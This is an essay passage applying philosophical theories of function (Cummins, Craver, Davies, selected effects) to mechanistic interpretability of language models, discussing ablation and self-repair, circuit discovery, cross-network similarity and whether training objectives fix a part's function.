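An ablation can mislead researchers about a part's importance if other parts compensate for the loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* reported in 2023 that removing one attention layer could make another compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to a word's score with the drop in that score when they removed the head. If the head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

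Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between texts. Sometimes the model did better with the head removed. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from a step that rescales the final list of numbers. Removing a head tends to make these numbers smaller, so the step amplifies what is left. The two researchers thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

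If ablating a head does no harm, that is poor evidence that the head has no function, because networks can self-repair: other heads may compensate, as a second kidney does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablation could pick out eight known backup heads from the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that were not main name-copying heads. Removing one head at a time hardly distinguished the backups from the others, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the main heads already removed, the score rose to 0.94.

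The function of the backup heads is harder to decide. If we want to explain how the model completes a sentence after someone removes its main name-copying heads, the backups' function is to take over. But researchers remove those heads only to study the results, and this doesn't happen to models in ordinary use. By the standards of biology, recovering from the removal would be a strange target capacity.

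Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these parts follow the same rule before and after the ablation, so they don't take over. Suppose a signal λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when we remove it. One part contributes 5λ to the score of the right answer, and a later part contributes 1 − 2λ.

| | First part | Later part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, λ = 1 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
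| Signal removed, λ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total falls by 3 instead of 5 because the later part was already opposing the first part, and the ablation ended that opposition. The later part therefore only appears to have repaired a loss of 2. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

To test this idea, they asked four language models whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that determined the answer. The researchers weakened or reversed this signal by different amounts and measured the effect on other parts, most of them single neurons. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable and roughly linear response, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the John and Mary task were also counterweights. These results cover only two narrow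 tasks, so other kinds of self-repair may work differently.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates two sources of repair in GPT-2 XL. Some heads normally lower the score of the word the model is about to choose, and they do so less after the damage. The remaining parts can also change what they contribute. When the researchers removed ten heads, the remaining parts supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair, and their share grew with further ablations. This doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues, since those parts may also have followed fixed rules. The researchers also found repair in a Pythia model after they stored some of its weights less precisely. Engineers often do this to save memory, so some kinds of damage occur outside experiments.

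If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a counterweight slightly hinders the intact model from giving the right answer, so it has a function only with respect to some other capacity of the model, such as limiting how strongly it favours an answer or continuing to work after damage. Craver's account would allow either function, because a mechanism can explain each capacity.

### Do heads and circuits form levels?

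Davies requires a hierarchy, in which organised capacities at a lower level produce a capacity at a higher one. In a trained network, the levels he needs are neurons or heads, the circuits they make up, and the behaviour those circuits produce. Layers aren't levels in this sense, because a late layer doesn't contain the earlier ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the later half of a language model's layers don't build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. This doesn't count against Davies, because it concerns the order in which the model works rather than the levels he requires.

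*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that levels may be harder to separate in a network than in a brain. Many different chemical arrangements in a living nerve cell could carry out the same computation. An artificial neuron has nothing beneath its arithmetic except the computer that runs it, so describing what it computes is much the same as describing how it works. But Davies requires only two levels, and a circuit made up of attention heads has them.

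A bigger problem is that the same part often contributes to many behaviours. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found only 14 that seemed to have a single job. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), small models that learned both operations mostly adapted their addition circuits to subtraction instead of forming new ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights in sparse models have a meaning people can understand, but it also acknowledges that one weight can take part in many circuits.

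*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured the consequences in five language models and six tasks, ranging from addition to science questions. With one method of finding circuits made of heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. With another method the difference was 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of all the components in either circuit, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent.

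A part can have several jobs and still belong to a real level. Kidneys clear waste and also release hormones, and Cummins's assembly-line worker could have a separate function for each product. But shared parts undermine Davies's attempt to limit the choice of capacity, which relies on identifying a system by what its parts do together. If nearly the same heads and MLPs add numbers, recall facts and copy names, we can identify the system and still not know which capacity is its own. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among heads that make a model repeat material from its prompt. Searches using different kinds of factual relation picked out different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly included a common group that also affected the other relations.

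Davies's other requirement, that analysts specify real mechanisms in the system, is more useful. Some researchers explain a model's answer with an attribution graph. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes how they first build a replacement model, which substitutes more readable features for the activity of the original model's MLPs. For a single prompt, the graph then shows how these features contribute to one another and to the answer.

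A feature of the replacement model might not correspond to anything in the original. By Davies's standard, we shouldn't assign the feature a function until we have found the corresponding part or activity in the original. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) shows how hard this can be. Its graphs treat the attention heads' behaviour as fixed, while its tests on the model let that behaviour change, and there is no standard way to group features. It also tested only one model, on questions that combine two facts, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains Kyoto. As in biology, though, this requirement rules out only imaginary functions.

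### Does interpretability research have a settled practice?

Amundson and Lauder trusted anatomists not to waste time on pointless analyses. Their reply works only if scientists in a field largely agree about what to explain and how. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of networks, is younger and less settled than anatomy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field "remains largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgement than on mathematical principles. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts how the field developed separately from an older community that studied language models, and how the two clashed when they met.

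Researchers still argue about which work counts as mechanistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a mechanistic explanation must concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe how causes lead step by step to the behaviour, and make claims that evidence could refute. They believe that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that we can assess how faithfully an explanation fits the model.

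Their four conditions distinguish the field from its neighbours, but they don't tell researchers which behaviour to choose. For example, the claim that a certain constant raises a network's mean output meets all four conditions. It is about the network, refers to a real part of it, identifies a cause and would be easy to refute.

The method for finding circuits is also unsettled. *CIRCUS* (2026) reports that analysts get different circuits when they make different choices, and that there is no principled way to tell lasting structure from accidents of the settings. It proposes running many settings and recording how often each connection appears. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this sensitivity to method from a circuit's sensitivity to the examples used. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reduces the sensitivity to examples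 with a modified search, which it tests by comparing the circuits found from four sets of 1,000 examples, all drawn from the same pool of about 10,000.

Even a familiar task may not be a single capacity. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found with one version of a task also worked on other versions, and often it did not. With the John and Mary task, all three models had pairs of versions where neither version's circuit worked on the other. An anatomist can watch a fish crush snails before examining its jaw, but interpretability researchers may have to look inside the model to discover that they have treated two behaviours as one.

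These disagreements make current practice a poor way to restrict what counts as a function. The methods mostly detect whether a part matters, much as the ENCODE researchers detected biochemical events. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise warns that ablating a head with several jobs can show that the head is important without showing what its function is. Practice could still improve, as ENCODE's did, if researchers adopted a stricter definition.

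### Can similarity between networks replace homology?

Amundson and Lauder also argued that anatomists can identify a part by common descent without first knowing its function. An attention head in a single network is easy to identify by its numbered position, but it is harder to say when heads in two networks are of the same kind.

Some networks do share an ancestor. Developers usually make a chatbot by further training a copy of a more basic model, so the tenth head in the chatbot's ninth layer descends from the head in the same position in the basic model. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweight behaviour in the basic versions of their four models. Descent can connect such parts much as it connects human arms and bats' wings, even if further training has changed what a head does.

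Networks that start from separate sets of random weights have no such connection. Similar parts in them are more like the wings of birds and butterflies, which evolved independently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines weak universality as the hypothesis that models generally converge on *analogous* solutions that follow common principles. Biologists also use "analogous" to describe traits that are similar without common descent.

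Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested how far such similarity goes. They compared 26 designs of language model and trained each up to 50 times from different random starts. For 100 short texts, they recorded which earlier words each head attended to, then found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 1.0 in an early layer but only about 0.70 in a middle one. In deeper layers, heads with poor matches tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer. A training method that keeps weights small made the heads more similar between runs.

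Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the immediately preceding word appeared at similar times in different training runs, but in different places in the network. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) trained a small model six times and used a statistical signal to pick out the heads for one task. In one run, all the chosen heads were in the first layer, while in another they were all in late layers.

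The researchers then removed the heads chosen in each run from the other run. In the run where the method had chosen late heads, removing those heads lowered the score from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing the first-layer heads, which the method had chosen only in the other run, lowered it to 0.251. The method had therefore missed heads that mattered at least as much as the ones it chose. Removing random late heads made almost no difference, but this control doesn't show whether removing random first-layer heads would have lowered the score by a similar amount.

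Different networks may have more in common when we describe them more abstractly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) suggests that two networks can learn the same features even if their lists of numbers look different, because rotating one set of features makes it match the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks with different circuits can share an abstract method of doing arithmetic. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks and brains share some features, but argues that systematic differences between them contradict strong claims that they converge.

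These comparisons rely on what the parts respond to or compute, so they support Rosenberg and Neander's point that similarity must consist in something besides descent. They don't show that a shared activity is a function, because two networks could independently develop the same useless side effect.

### A developer's choice and an auditor's

If interests decide which capacities count, we need to know whose interests matter. Physiologists have shared an interest in circulation for centuries, but a company may study one behaviour of its model because customers complained about it, and an auditor may study another because a law requires her to check for it. Both have good reasons, but their choices can change with a new product or law.

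Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write letters, and one of its attention heads copies names from earlier in the text. The developer wants to explain how the model addresses each letter to the right patient, so relative to her question, the head's function is to supply the recipient's name. An auditor wants to explain how the model sometimes puts another patient's name in the letter. If the same head supplies that name, its function relative to the auditor's question is to leak it, and both claims about the head's function can be true.

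The developer has one advantage over a physiologist because she built the model for a purpose. Relative to her intentions, the whole model has the function of writing correct letters. But she didn't design that head to copy names, and she may not know it exists. We can therefore use her intentions to identify which of the model's behaviours are mistakes, but not to determine what each part is for. The auditor can still call the leak a failure of the product, even if every head is doing what training shaped it to do.

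Kästner and Crook's appeal to safety could give developers and auditors a shared interest. It would probably favour explaining leaks and invented sources over explaining why a network produces "Tuesday" after a comma. But harmful behaviours would then be among the first target capacities, which is the opposite of what critics of Cummins wanted. This doesn't make the explanations bad, since a safety researcher needs to know which parts of a network contribute to a leak.

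*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that contrasting the study of a network's mechanisms with the study of its behaviour is misleading, because describing the behaviour is part of finding the mechanism. This supports giving researchers' interests a modest role in function claims. A report that a head "copies names" should state which inputs the researchers used, how they scored the outputs and what they were trying to explain. The network would still have other capacities, but readers would know which one the function claim was about.

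### Could the training objective fix the target capacity?

Training a network already means reducing an explicit measure of error, called the loss. We might therefore say that a part of the network has a function only if it helps to reduce the loss. The training program would then supply the target capacity, so we would not choose it ourselves.

The proposal works well for the tiny network whose part *a* copies an input of 0 or 1 and whose part *b* adds 0.1. Suppose the desired outputs are 0 and 1. Each output is 0.1 too high, so the mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. Without *b*, the error is 0. Part *b* therefore has no function relative to this objective, even though it raises the mean output. Training would also shrink it. The error is *b*², so its slope is 2*b* = 0.2, and a training step of size 0.1 changes *b* to

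0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08

If the desired outputs were 0.1 and 1.1 instead, *b* would reduce the error from 0.01 to 0, so it would have a function. If the objective measured only whether the network ranked its inputs correctly, *b* would make no difference. Training might then leave *b* unchanged, and it would persist like the noise a heart makes.

We can understand the proposal in two ways. On a goal-based version, like Boorse's, a part's function is what it now contributes to reducing the loss. On a historical version, like Griffiths's, its function is what the part did during training that helped to reduce the loss and so shaped the weights. The historical version does better with untrained networks, because it assigns no function to a head whose random weights happen to reduce the loss slightly.

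The historical version works for trained networks only if training is enough like selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that it is. If we treat the negative of the loss as fitness, each step of training retains and builds on changes that tend to increase fitness. These changes are not random, as mutations are, because the training program calculates which direction should help. The paper accepts this difference and doesn't call the process *natural* selection. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) gives some mathematical support. It compares ordinary training with a process that makes small random changes to a network's weights and selects among them according to the loss. Averaged over many runs of this process, the weights changed in the same way as in ordinary training.

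A defender of selected effects could still object that ordinary training adjusts one network, whereas evolution involves competing individuals that reproduce. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether selection requires a population or only a process that keeps some effects and removes others. If training doesn't count as selection, we can still use the goal-based version.

Both versions count as functions some effects that people would rather exclude. A model can reduce its loss by repeating falsehoods, insults and private telephone numbers from its training text, so a part that helps it do this would have that function. The head that favours "Tuesday" after a comma might also have a function, if "Tuesday" was slightly more common after commas in the training text. The objective excludes effects that don't improve prediction, but predicting a vast collection of text is such a broad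 capacity that very small regularities can contribute to it.

The historical version also leaves out capacities that no training favoured. Suppose a bank discovers that a model trained only to predict text can detect fraudulent invoices. A part that helps it do this has a causal-role function in detecting fraud, but that isn't why training shaped the part. McClamrock's treatment of artifacts might allow the bank's intentions to give the model as a whole a function, but those intentions couldn't easily give one to an attention head the bank has never heard of.

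Self-repair shows how much the details of training matter. Lad and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-2 used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's activity during training. A network trained this way may reduce its loss by having some parts compensate for others, so compensation could be one of its selected effects. *The Hydra Effect* found compensation in models trained without dropout too, where it's more likely to be a by-product of something else that training favoured. Two heads could therefore compensate in the same way even though only one of them has compensation as its historical function.

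Many language models are also trained on more than one objective, first to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. A head may have formed because it helped the model to imitate angry arguments, and survived further training because it helps the model to recognise and avoid them. Biologists face a similar question about which function to assign to wings that first kept insects warm and later enabled them to fly. We could give priority to the latest objective, but we would have to say how much training on it is needed to replace the old function.

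A training objective can limit which contributions count as functions, but it does not determine which parts make them. Several circuits in the same small network can perform the same logical operation, and separately trained models may differ in their predictions as well as their internal arrangement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found a phase of training in which models' predictions grew less alike even as each model came closer to its target.

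Historical evidence is easier to obtain for networks than for animals. Researchers can save copies of a network throughout training and compare them, as they did to track the heads that attend to the previous word. This shows when a head appeared, but not which of its effects training favoured. To test that, they could retrain a small model on text without repeated names. If the head that suppresses repeated names no longer formed, while similar heads for other tasks did, they would have good evidence that training had favoured the head for handling names. Repeating the experiment from several random starts would help to rule out chance, but for the largest models even one extra training run could be too expensive.
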